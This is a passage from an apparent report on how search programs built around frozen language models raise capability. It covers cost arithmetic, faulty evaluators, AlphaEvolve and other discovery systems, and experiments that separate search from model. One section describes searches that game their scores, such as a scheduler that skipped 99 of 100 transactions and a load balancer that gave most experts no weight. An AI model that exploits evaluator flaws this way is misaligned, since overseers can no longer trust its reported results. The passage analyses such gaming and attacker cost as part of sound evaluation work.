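A search program can save partial progress and build on it in later tries. Suppose a task needs five successive improvements, and the model finds each one with probability 0.05. If the evaluator can detect only the finished result, the model must make all five in a single try, which has probability $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. That takes about 3.2 million tries on average. If the program can check and keep each improvement, each takes 20 tries on average, and all five take about 100. At 5 cents a try, this reduces the average cost from $160,000 to $5.

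For $m$ improvements, each with probability $q$, the two expected costs are

$$\text{all at once: } \frac{c}{q^m} \qquad\qquad \text{one at a time: } \frac{cm}{q}$$

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a generator that flips a fair coin for each digit and has to produce a string of $D$ zeros. The generator needs $D \cdot 2^D$ flips on average if the evaluator judges only complete strings, but $2D$ if it judges every digit. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million flips compared with 40.

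Tries in an evolutionary search use more tokens than fresh ones because the prompt includes the current program and some of its history. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that they use nearly six times as many on average. When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolutionary search had a large advantage only on a geometry puzzle with a long path of small improvements. A sixfold increase is small compared with the 32,000-fold saving in the example, but it can cancel the benefit of evolutionary search when a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit.

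The $5 figure assumes that the evaluator scores each improvement separately. If the first three improvements raise the score only when all three are present, the model has to find them together, which takes $20^3 = 8{,}000$ tries. The last two take another 40 tries, bringing the total cost to $402. Most of the cost therefore comes from the longest stretch without a rise in score. This is why *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to using these searches in computer systems research, recommends smooth scores that reward small advances. Some improvements may also be less likely than others. If the fifth had a probability of one in 10,000, finding that one alone would cost $500.

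Another assumption is that there are no dead ends, meaning improvements that raise the score but lead nowhere. Suppose that half of the improvements at each of the first four steps are dead ends, and that the program gives up on a candidate after 100 fruitless tries. The whole task then takes about 580 tries ($29) if the program goes back one step each time it gives up, or about 2,120 tries ($106) if it starts again from the beginning. Evolutionary systems that keep some mediocre candidates can go back to one of those. A program that cannot tell it is stuck may spend its whole budget on one dead end.

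Scores that arrive late cause similar trouble. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the score reflects each choice one step too late. A program that uses this score only to pick its next step does no better than one with no score, but a program that can undo its last step can still benefit from it. The paper also proves that a method with carefully randomised backtracking can stop many kinds of scoring error from building up over a long task.

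### When the evaluator is wrong

In the cases so far, the searcher could recognise a success. When it can't, extra tries soon stop helping. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's tries at each mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the share answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. A majority vote picks the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more tries only make the vote more likely to pick it.

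An evaluator that makes occasional mistakes can be almost as unhelpful when successes are rare. Let $\tau$ be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose the model is right 0.1% of the time, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 tries it accepts about 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right.

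More tries do not raise this figure. If the program submits one accepted answer at random, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after $k$ tries is

$$S_k = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

After 1,000 tries, there is a 63% chance that the model has produced a correct answer, but only a 9% chance that the program submits one. After 10,000 tries, the model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the chance that the program submits one is still 9%.

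Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming exercises. They let models resample until a program passed the exercise's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models got more faulty programs past the ordinary tests. Some could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited resampling. When the researchers set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined. These models are old and the exercises were easy, so the numbers may not carry over, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

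False acceptances are most common on hard tasks, because $p$ falls and $f$ usually does not. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts and 49% of the solutions to problems that had needed five to eight, while AI judges rejected far fewer.

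A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the 0.1% example, another evaluator with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%. But unrelated mistakes are hard to arrange. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

The evaluator has reduced 1,000 candidates to about 11, one of them correct, so each has about a 9% chance of being right. That is good enough for a searcher who can test all 11 properly, but one who can try only a single candidate will probably fail.

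Scoring partial progress also reduces the damage from a faulty evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in the five-improvement example wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If it judges only finished results, about one in 32,000 accepted results is genuine, because real successes are so rare. If it judges each step, 84% of accepted improvements are genuine, and all five are genuine in about 42% of completed runs.

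### Searches that exploit the score

These calculations treat the evaluator's mistakes as random. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate systematically selects for those mistakes, even if no one intends it, because a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can outscore every candidate that doesn't.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of search exploiting a gap in the evaluator. The task was to schedule batches of 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that a schedule did not repeat a transaction but not that it included all of them. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each batch, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of the method's 40 independent runs found this trick. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding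 it and 40 runs have an 87% chance. The same formula applies to real solutions, so a bigger search budget raises the chance of finding both real solutions and tricks like this one.

Evolutionary search then spreads the exploit, because it picks high-scoring programs as parents. In the comparison by tokens, the 69 best distinct programs from the worst run on this task all used the same trick. *Let the Barbarians In* reports a search that was supposed to balance work among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large model. The search got a high score by giving 97% of the experts no weight.

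People usually repair such flaws after they see the result. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a search for better ways to manage a model's working memory produced two exploits that both broke an output rule the evaluator did not enforce. The researchers threw out the run's final program and reported an earlier one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) tries to prevent cheating by having a separate AI agent inspect the code of each candidate that passes. Suspected cheats can't be used to generate new candidates. The inspection takes extra compute, and the inspector can be wrong.

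Searches that exploit simulator bugs cause errors in both directions in capability tests. A tester who searches against a simulated network may count break-ins that rely on such a bug and would fail anywhere else. An attacker who practises on the same simulator may spend the whole budget perfecting those break-ins.

### What makes a gain large and cheap

The cost of a stepwise search is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{c_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{check}} + c_{\text{fail}}}{q_i}$$

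where $q_i$ is the chance of finding improvement $i$, and the three costs are those of one model call, one evaluation and one failure. Failures belong in every term because almost all tries fail. The sum leaves out the cost of building the evaluator, which the searcher pays once.

The model must have some chance of making progress at every step. If any $q_i$ is zero, the search never finishes, and a step with a very small $q_i$ can take more attempts than all the other steps together. Partial scores avoid such small $q_i$ by dividing a jump the model almost never makes into steps it sometimes makes.

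The evaluator must be cheap and fast as well as accurate. In the five-step example, 100 model calls cost $5. If each check were a laboratory experiment that cost $200 and took a week, the search would take nearly two years if the experiments ran one after another. It would cost about $20,000, and a cheaper model could save at most $5 of that.

For search to help, failures must also be tolerable. If each failed try against a real network had a 2% chance of alerting its owner, who would then shut the attacker out, the attacker would complete all five steps only about one time in five. Practising on a private copy, such as the stranger's simulated network, removes this risk if the copy is accurate.

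When all of these conditions hold, search can produce very large gains for very little money. The circle puzzle meets them almost perfectly, since even a slight increase in the radii counts as progress and a bad arrangement harms nobody. Many tasks meet only some of the conditions.

### Whether search reveals an ability or creates one

A search program around a frozen model may complete a task that the model fails when simply asked. The model wrote every candidate and its weights never changed, which could suggest that it had the ability all along. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited tries, a model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability would eventually solve every problem.

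By this argument, a machine that types characters at random can write software, because it also gives every text a non-zero probability. Nobody would credit it with that ability. The coin-flipping generator of Botta and colleagues reaches its target in about $2D$ flips because the evaluator contains the answer. In that extreme case, the search succeeds even though the generator has no ability for it to reveal.

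A scaffold can also get a model to complete a task it could not do alone. One example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the moves themselves usually fail beyond five or six discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disc puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their program made a fresh request for every move, discarded overlong or badly formatted replies, and repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

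If a single reply is correct with probability $p$ and has one main rival, the leading answer after this vote is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3}$$

At $p = 0.999$, a run of a million single replies will almost certainly include an error, while the vote gives about a 99.9% chance of a run with none. The method doesn't need an outside evaluator, but the correct answer has to be the most likely one at every step. It would fail on the five improvements above, where the model is wrong 95% of the time.

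Even so, the gains from search depend heavily on the model. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from an older family, Pythia, on the programming problems where Gemma-2B had improved 300-fold. With the same evaluator and the same 10,000 tries, none of the eight solved any of the problems.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the task is specific. In the five-step example, the model makes the fifth improvement with probability 0.05 when its prompt contains the first four. From the original prompt, the same weights complete all five with probability three in ten million. The search shows that the model can make each improvement, and it adds a way to combine them with little compute, which the model lacked. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model "has" an ability without specifying the prompt, the evaluator and the budget.

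Some of the ability may also come from the person running the search. Meyerson and colleagues divided their puzzle into single moves and put a correct strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Someone who cannot find a strategy for their own task, or divide it into steps a model can do, would not get a million correct steps from the same program.

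## What discovery systems have found, and at what cost

Researchers have run outside search on open problems in mathematics and engineering, where a model can't have memorised the answer because nobody had found it yet. They have mostly published case reports of searches they thought worth writing up. The results are often easy to check, but the costs are harder to compare because one paper includes only model fees and another gives no price.

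### FunSearch

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch also found better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible.

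In FunSearch, people supplied the evaluator and a program with one function left open, and the model rewrote only that function, 10 to 20 lines of Python. Novikov and colleagues, who compare FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, report that FunSearch used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. It needed millions of samples, and the evaluator had to score each one within about 20 minutes on a single processor. Even at a tenth of a cent per sample, a million samples would cost $1,000.

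### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

By 2025, AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples. It used two ordinary Gemini 2.0 models, the faster Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Pro to produce occasional better ones. It could rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and its prompts included scores, program outputs and background material as well as earlier solutions. Both the models and the scaffold had improved, so the thousandfold drop in samples can't be credited to either alone.

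AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice on 4×4 matrices, first on blocks and then inside them, takes $7 \times 7 = 49$. Until AlphaEvolve, nobody in the 56 years since had found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

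Saving one multiplication matters because it compounds. Treating a large matrix as a 4×4 matrix of blocks, and each block the same way, takes about $n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.793}$ multiplications for $n \times n$ matrices, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method. For matrices of side 1,024 there are five levels of blocks, and the saving is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 10\%$$

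Novikov and colleagues had the model improve a standard numerical program that looks for multiplication methods by gradual adjustment, and this program, rather than the model, produced the 48-multiplication method. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points and rewarded the versions that reached the lowest count. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half values, so that a method that was only approximately right would not pass. In the paper's printed example, the model made 15 successive changes, such as adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. A search that could score only the finished program would have had to find all 15 changes at once.

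AlphaEvolve improved on the best known matrix multiplication methods for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in other parts of mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements are tiny. In the puzzle with 26 circles, AlphaEvolve raised the best total by 0.07%, to 2.6358. Some of the old records were also easy to beat. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) matched or beat several of AlphaEvolve's results with standard optimisation software.

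Novikov and colleagues do not give a price, but they say the system can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. At that rate, a run with a thousand candidates would take 100,000 hours. By comparison, Sander's entire circle-packing run took about eight hours on a home PC.

### Sixty-seven problems, with the failures left in

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the success rate. It reports on all 67 problems on which the team ran AlphaEvolve, including ones they tried only briefly. The system reached the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several cases, and fell short of it on others. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours.

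They also report that beating the published limit on one problem cost a few dollars in model fees. The problem is an inequality from analysis in which a better example function lowers the known upper limit on a constant. The least expensive approach was to run a cheap model many times. It needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model but cost roughly 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, so each result cost roughly between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. But on a harder problem, about sets of points called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

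Fees were low partly because the model usually wrote search programs instead of solutions. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and could try millions of candidates in that time. A single call to the model can therefore start a large amount of very cheap ordinary computing. This only works when the evaluator is a quick calculation.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results.

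Sometimes a small hint was enough to improve AlphaEvolve's results. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set small. In a two-dimensional grid of side $q$, where $q$ is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve without hints found sets that left out a number of points that grew like $q \log q$. The researchers then told it only that it was possible to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later ones that matched it. So a published result can reduce the computation later searches need, even if it contains no method, because it gives them a target.

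Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. This limits its use in pure mathematics more than in engineering, where a good combination of known techniques is often enough.

### From laboratory system to product

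Google's customers are mostly engineers of this sort. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and the product went on general sale on 9 July 2026, less than 14 months after the research paper. Customers can run their evaluators on their own machines and exchange only candidate programs and their scores with Google.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) gives the size of a few runs. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 iterations. Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest machine-learning pipelines. FM Logistic found warehouse routes 10.4% better than ones it had already optimised heavily. A laboratory at Old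 Dominion University used about 500 evaluations to arrive at a model of ageing that biologists had published in the 1990s. The laboratory says AlphaEvolve did this without prior knowledge of that literature, though it may well have been in Gemini's training data.

Google chose these testimonials for an advertisement, and none of them includes what the customer spent or how many other projects failed. They do show that organisations with no part in building Gemini can get useful gains from it in very different fields, with a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that their system, AlphaEvolve, took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), a job that had previously taken people months.

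### Open versions and the Zarankiewicz numbers

Before AlphaEvolve was available as a product, outside programmers wrote open versions of it, including OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, which anyone can download and connect to a model of their choice. The company Sakana AI designed *ShinkaEvolve* to need far fewer samples. The 26-circle puzzle became the usual test of whether a copy worked. In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma set out to match or exceed AlphaEvolve's total of about 2.635.

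Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) at MIT and ETH Zürich then used OpenEvolve on mathematics that Google had not done. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* describes their attempts to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, without any three rows and three columns crossing only at ones. The largest possible number of ones is called a Zarankiewicz number. Other mathematicians had already proved upper limits for the grid sizes in the paper, so a grid that reaches the limit settles the exact value.

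The researchers ran searches for 51 sizes, seven of which had known answers. Each search had at least three phases of 100 iterations. A phase took about ten minutes, and each size cost an estimated $15 to $30. For the early work, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from early 2025 or before. They found that these models could design a decent basic program, but getting close to the upper limits took Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger and more recent model.

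The searches settled the values for three open sizes (116 ones for the 11×21 grid, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22) and gave lower bounds for the other 41. As far as Bhan and colleagues know, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes before. On the seven sizes whose true values were already known, the search reached the true value in four and missed it in three, which suggests that a good number of the 41 new bounds are also below the true value.

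At $15 to $30 a size, the 51 searches cost $765 to $1,530 in total. They produced seven grids that are provably the best possible, four of which only confirmed old results, so each of the seven cost roughly $110 to $220 in fees. This estimate excludes the work people did to adapt the method to the problem. They restated the problem in terms of grids because models handle grids better than networks of points and lines, gave partial credit to grids that broke the rule only slightly, and told the model not to fall back on pure random search when they saw it doing so.

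### Ten records for $27.72

The circle-packing study from September 2026 is the cheapest of these case reports and the easiest to misread. Sander used Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model from Anthropic, and kept only the best program so far instead of a population of programs. Each request contained that program, a table of the results so far and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. The model returned one new idea and a complete new program. That program had two minutes per puzzle size to find a good packing, and a separate checker with zero tolerance for overlaps then verified the result.

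| Part of the run | Model fees | Sum of radii over all twelve sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | $0 | 59.39 |
| Requests 1 to 5 | $4.96 | 59.96 |
| Requests 6 to 14 | $22.76 | 59.98 |

The first $5 bought nearly all of the improvement the model made. Of the $27.72 total, $11.41 went to five programs that did not beat the best one found by then. Sander calculates that a simple rule for stopping when progress stalls would have halved the cost with almost no loss, though such a rule is easier to pick after seeing the run.

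The starting program had already beaten all ten records, and it accounts for more than three quarters of the total gain over them. The records were also very weak. They came from Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998. On 16 August 2026, Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was complete only up to 100 circles and had no entry for any of the ten sizes, so the records Sander beat could have been there for a few weeks at most.

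All ten records were also lower than records for fewer circles, which should not happen. Anyone can turn a packing of 100 circles into one of 101 by putting a tiny extra circle in a gap, so the record for 101 has to be higher than the record for 100. But the 101-circle record that Sander beat was 5.164, and the table already had 5.262 for 100. For 102 circles, adding two tiny circles to the website's 100-circle packing would have raised the record by about 4.1%, compared with 5.2% from Sander's run.

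The run also included 26 and 32 circles, two sizes that many people had competed over. It matched those records or came within a millionth of them, but beat neither. These results are still impressive for such a small script, and they are a fairer measure of what the $27.72 bought than the ten records.

The price leaves out the time Sander spent on the starting program, the checker and the loop. Two days of work at $50 an hour would come to $800, nearly 30 times the model fees. The price also leaves out at least one project that went badly. Sander tried the same approach on MIPLIB, a standard collection of problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and 75% of the attempts failed to produce working code.

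But Sander published the code, so anyone repeating the circle search can now skip most of this labour. The low figure is therefore about right for a repeat, but it understates what the original search took.

### Counting the searches that failed

The MIPLIB result appears in one sentence among the paper's limitations. Most failed searches probably go unreported. If a researcher tries ten problems at $28 each and publishes the one that worked, the model fees per success are $280, but a reader who sees only the published paper can't tell. Repeated runs on one problem can hide fees in the same way. Cognizant (2026), a technology company whose solver broke the record for 27 circles in August, found that whether its solver matched a record at a given size could depend on the random seed, the number that starts off the program's random choices.

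Even Georgiev and colleagues' list of 67 problems is not a random sample. They chose mostly problems that can be written as a score to maximise, since AlphaEvolve is designed for those. A high success rate on this list does not carry over to problems without such a score.

These papers also don't establish how much a gain on one task helps with others. Bhan and colleagues ran a fresh search for each of their 51 sizes. The transfer that Georgiev and colleagues found was within one family of problems. They got better results by working on related problems together, and they sometimes scored programs on many sizes at once so that AlphaEvolve would look for one that works at every size. That is harder for the system, but it produced some of their most interesting mathematics.

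None of this weakens the evidence for cheap gains, because one checked example is enough to show that they exist. Anyone can count the ones in an 11×21 grid and confirm that no three rows and three columns break the rule. A developer who claimed that outsiders cannot get new results out of a released model for a few dollars would be wrong. But a developer can't use a collection of successes to estimate how likely such gains are on a particular dangerous task.

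### Searching once and reusing the result

The cost of a search also matters less if other people can use what it found. If a search costs $F$, and $n$ people then use the result at a running cost of $u$ each, the average cost per person is

$$\frac{F}{n} + u$$

When 1,000 users share the cost of a $28 search, it adds less than three cents to each user's cost. How useful the result is to them depends on its type, since a circle packing solves one problem but a program may also work on inputs that its maker never saw.

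*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), from November, is a good example of the more useful kind, because the thing being improved was the way a frozen model runs. A transformer, the usual design for current AI models, passes its input through a stack of blocks, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally the input passes through each block once. But whoever runs the model can send the hidden state $h$ through the same block $B$ several times,

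$$h^{(k+1)} = B\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

which gives the model more computing without changing any weights. Done carelessly, this makes the answers worse. The researchers therefore had another AI model search for programs that decide which blocks to repeat, when to do so, and how to blend the results back in.

In the searches with a reported time, the search model tried 80 candidates, and evaluating them took between 3.4 and 7.2 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card. The researchers then left the program unchanged, and the improved model ran without further help from the search model. For one image generator, the chosen program raised the score from 38.6% to 44.4% on a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, using about a fifth of the usual computing. For a video model, the chosen program reduced the mismatch by 61% when the camera returned to an earlier scene, but used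 1.8 times as much computing. The gain was nearly as large on 80 scenes not used in the search.

The gains on text were much smaller. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, went from 63.8% to 65.5% on 4,145 science and reasoning questions, or about 69 more correct answers. An existing looping method that needed no such search already gave 51 of those. The researchers ran a separate search for each setting, so they have not shown that a program found for one model works on another. The reusable result is a better way to run one particular model on new inputs.

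This kind of search needs much more access than Sander had, since Sander only sent text to a commercial model and received text back. To repeat a block, a person has to hold the weights and control the software that runs them, so in practice the model must be open-weight or the person must work for its developer. Inspecting the model's internals also helped. On one image model, the search model could write small programs to inspect the hidden states while a candidate ran, and the fast version it found scored 60.5%. Without those observations, a similar search produced a fast version that scored 52.4%, although it also used less computing. The researchers ran each search only once, so some of the gap could be luck.

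Someone who reuses the program needs the weights of the model it improves but doesn't need access to the search model, which in that experiment was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could notice such a search while it was running and cut off the account. Once the program was public, cutting off the account would not stop anyone with the weights from getting the gain.

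## Experiments that separate the search from the model

A published discovery depends on a model, a search program and the people who framed the problem. To learn how much each contributes, researchers have to vary one while holding the others fixed. They can remove part of the search, swap the model, rewrite the prompt, or replace the whole search with plain repeated sampling at the same cost. They also have to run each version several times, because the same search can produce very different results from one run to the next.

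### Why the gain does not divide neatly

In a hypothetical example, a weak model solves 10% of a set of tasks alone and 30% inside a search program, while a strong model solves 40% alone and 75% inside the same program.

| | Alone | With search | Added by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Strong model | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Added by the stronger model | 30 points | 45 points | |

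The strong model with search solves 65 points more than the weak model alone. Search accounts for 20 of those points if the model stays weak, and the better model accounts for 30 if nobody searches. The other 15 appear only when the two come together:

$$75 - 40 - 30 + 10 = 15$$

Statisticians call this an interaction. These 15 points belong to neither the search nor the model alone, and more measurement would not divide them.

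Suppose a framework sets its threshold at 70%. A tester who measured a 20-point gain from search on the weak model and added it to the strong model's 40% would predict 60%, wrongly placing the strong model below the threshold. Scaling by ratio also fails, because search triples the weak model's success rate, and tripling 40% gives an impossible 120%. Search helps the strong model more in percentage points but the weak model more as a ratio, so anyone who claims that gains grow with model strength has to specify which measure they mean.

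An experiment needs all four cells to find the interaction between the model and the search. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with one component removed at a time, averaging three runs per setting. To remove evolution, they gave the model the same starting program in every request, so that no progress accumulated. In other versions they took out the background material, used only a small model, let the system rewrite just one function, or stopped it from improving its own prompts. They tested all five removals on matrix multiplication, but only the removal of evolution and of background material on a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every removal made the results clearly worse.

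This is good evidence that evolution helped on those two problems. But Novikov and colleagues did not report results for the small model without evolution, so they fill only three of the four cells. They also chose problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, where search was likely to look useful.

### Plain sampling at the same cost

Removing evolution from a search is a fair test only if the version without it gets the same resources. Researchers usually match the number of candidate programs, even though an evolutionary candidate uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh one. Oved and colleagues compared the two by tokens. They replayed 600 logged searches, with 40 runs of each of three evolutionary methods on each of five tasks. Each run had 200 iterations and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For the baseline, they generated 8,000 independent programs per task from the task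 description alone.

With the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task. It won by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Despite the sixfold price difference, the switch to tokens only lowered evolution's average advantage from 8.5% to 6.9%, because sampling had nearly levelled off and gained little from the extra tries. The last doubling of samples improved the best score by less than half a percent on three of the five tasks. Evolution was still improving when the pool of samples ran out, so a longer comparison might have favoured it more. Throwing out invalid programs had a much larger effect. On the transaction-scheduling task, it reduced one method's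 score from about five times the baseline's to 2% above it.

A 5% margin can also be large. On the circle puzzle, two of the methods beat sampling by 4%, roughly the difference between totals of 2.53 and 2.63, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement was 0.07%. If a capability test counts a task as complete only above a fixed score, a few percent can decide the result.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) equalised spending rather than tokens, giving each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same sparse prompts. One baseline sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other, sequential sampling, showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scores, and asked for more. Independent sampling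 matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could account for some of these results. But they found a similar pattern on ten hard optimisation problems. With 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that made ShinkaEvolve, so the test did not come from a competitor.

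Memory still helped on some problems. On the circle puzzle, independent sampling reached 2.632, while sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve both reached about 2.636, within a ten-thousandth of each other. On the touching-spheres problem in 11 dimensions, none of the $20 searches placed more than 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve placed 593. Google probably spent much more and supplied more expert knowledge, but the comparison can't separate the effects of spending and expertise.

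*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a search that keeps only the best program found so far and prompts the model for edits to it. The plain-sampling baseline requested the same number of edits, always to the original program. Keeping the best program gave higher scores on circle packing and the best single result on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but made no significant difference on a problem about sets of whole numbers. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, the method scored 2.635983 on circle packing after 14 rounds of 512 candidates, slightly above every earlier published result. The run took under five hours on eight data-centre chips.

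Beck and colleagues also tried changing the model's weights during the search. This often raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score, because the changes favoured reliable answers over rare excellent ones. A search keeps only the best program, so freezing the model worked better on these tasks.

Results in mathematical proof are similar. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *OEIS Open* (2026), evolves a shared population of unfinished proofs and can pass individual gaps to a specialised prover. It solved nine open Erdős problems. *Eureka* (2026) reports that a basic loop alternating between a model and an automatic proof checker solved the same nine, so the more elaborate search reduced the cost of the hardest proofs but did not solve any additional problems.

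In price comparisons like these, researchers often average the cost of successful attempts only. *h1* (2026) does this in its comparison of costs with AlphaProof Nexus, and omits one Erdős problem because all of its own attempts at that problem timed out. An evaluator estimating what an attacker would spend has to include the cost of failed attempts.

Plain sampling is itself a simple search, so search can still improve on a single answer even when sampling ties with evolution. A tie means that an evaluator can measure most of the gain, and an outsider can get most of it, without an elaborate harness. On a task like the Heilbronn problem, where small improvements keep coming, an evaluator who used only independent samples would stop too early. Keeping the best program and asking the model to edit it takes little more code and covers many of those cases.

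### One run is not enough

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues repeated each search 40 times and worked out what a researcher would have concluded from fewer runs. On a task that involved planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres, a method called EvoX ranked last of three by the average result of a single run, but first by the best of 40 runs. On the circle puzzle, a single OpenEvolve run reached 2.547 on average, while the best of 40 reached 2.623.

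The experiments showed no general rule for dividing a budget between more runs and longer ones. On a task about scheduling requests to AI models, a tenth of the full budget worked best as four runs of 196 iterations with EvoX, but as 36 runs of 22 iterations with OpenEvolve. A tester who runs one search sees one result from a wide range, while an attacker who can run it 40 times keeps the best. The tester should either run the search as many times as the assumed attacker could, or estimate the attacker's best result from the spread of results across fewer runs.

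Repeated scoring matters as well as repeated searching. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design scaffolds to help a small model answer competition mathematics questions. The scaffolds that scored best on the 2024 questions were more than ten points less accurate on the 2025 questions. The later questions were probably harder, but a simple majority vote dropped only about five points and beat every scaffold the searches had found. The searches had partly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. When the researchers scored the promising scaffolds again before choosing one, independent sampling found one about as good as a ten-answer majority vote.

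### Better searches and worse ones

Some search designs are much cheaper than others. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) modified OpenEvolve to ask for up to seven different programs in a single reply, with more when progress stalls and fewer when it is steady. They tested it on five mathematical tasks and three tasks in speeding up graphics-chip code, with two Gemini models and five runs per setting. At equal model fees, TurboEvolve had the highest top score in 15 of 16 combinations of task and model.

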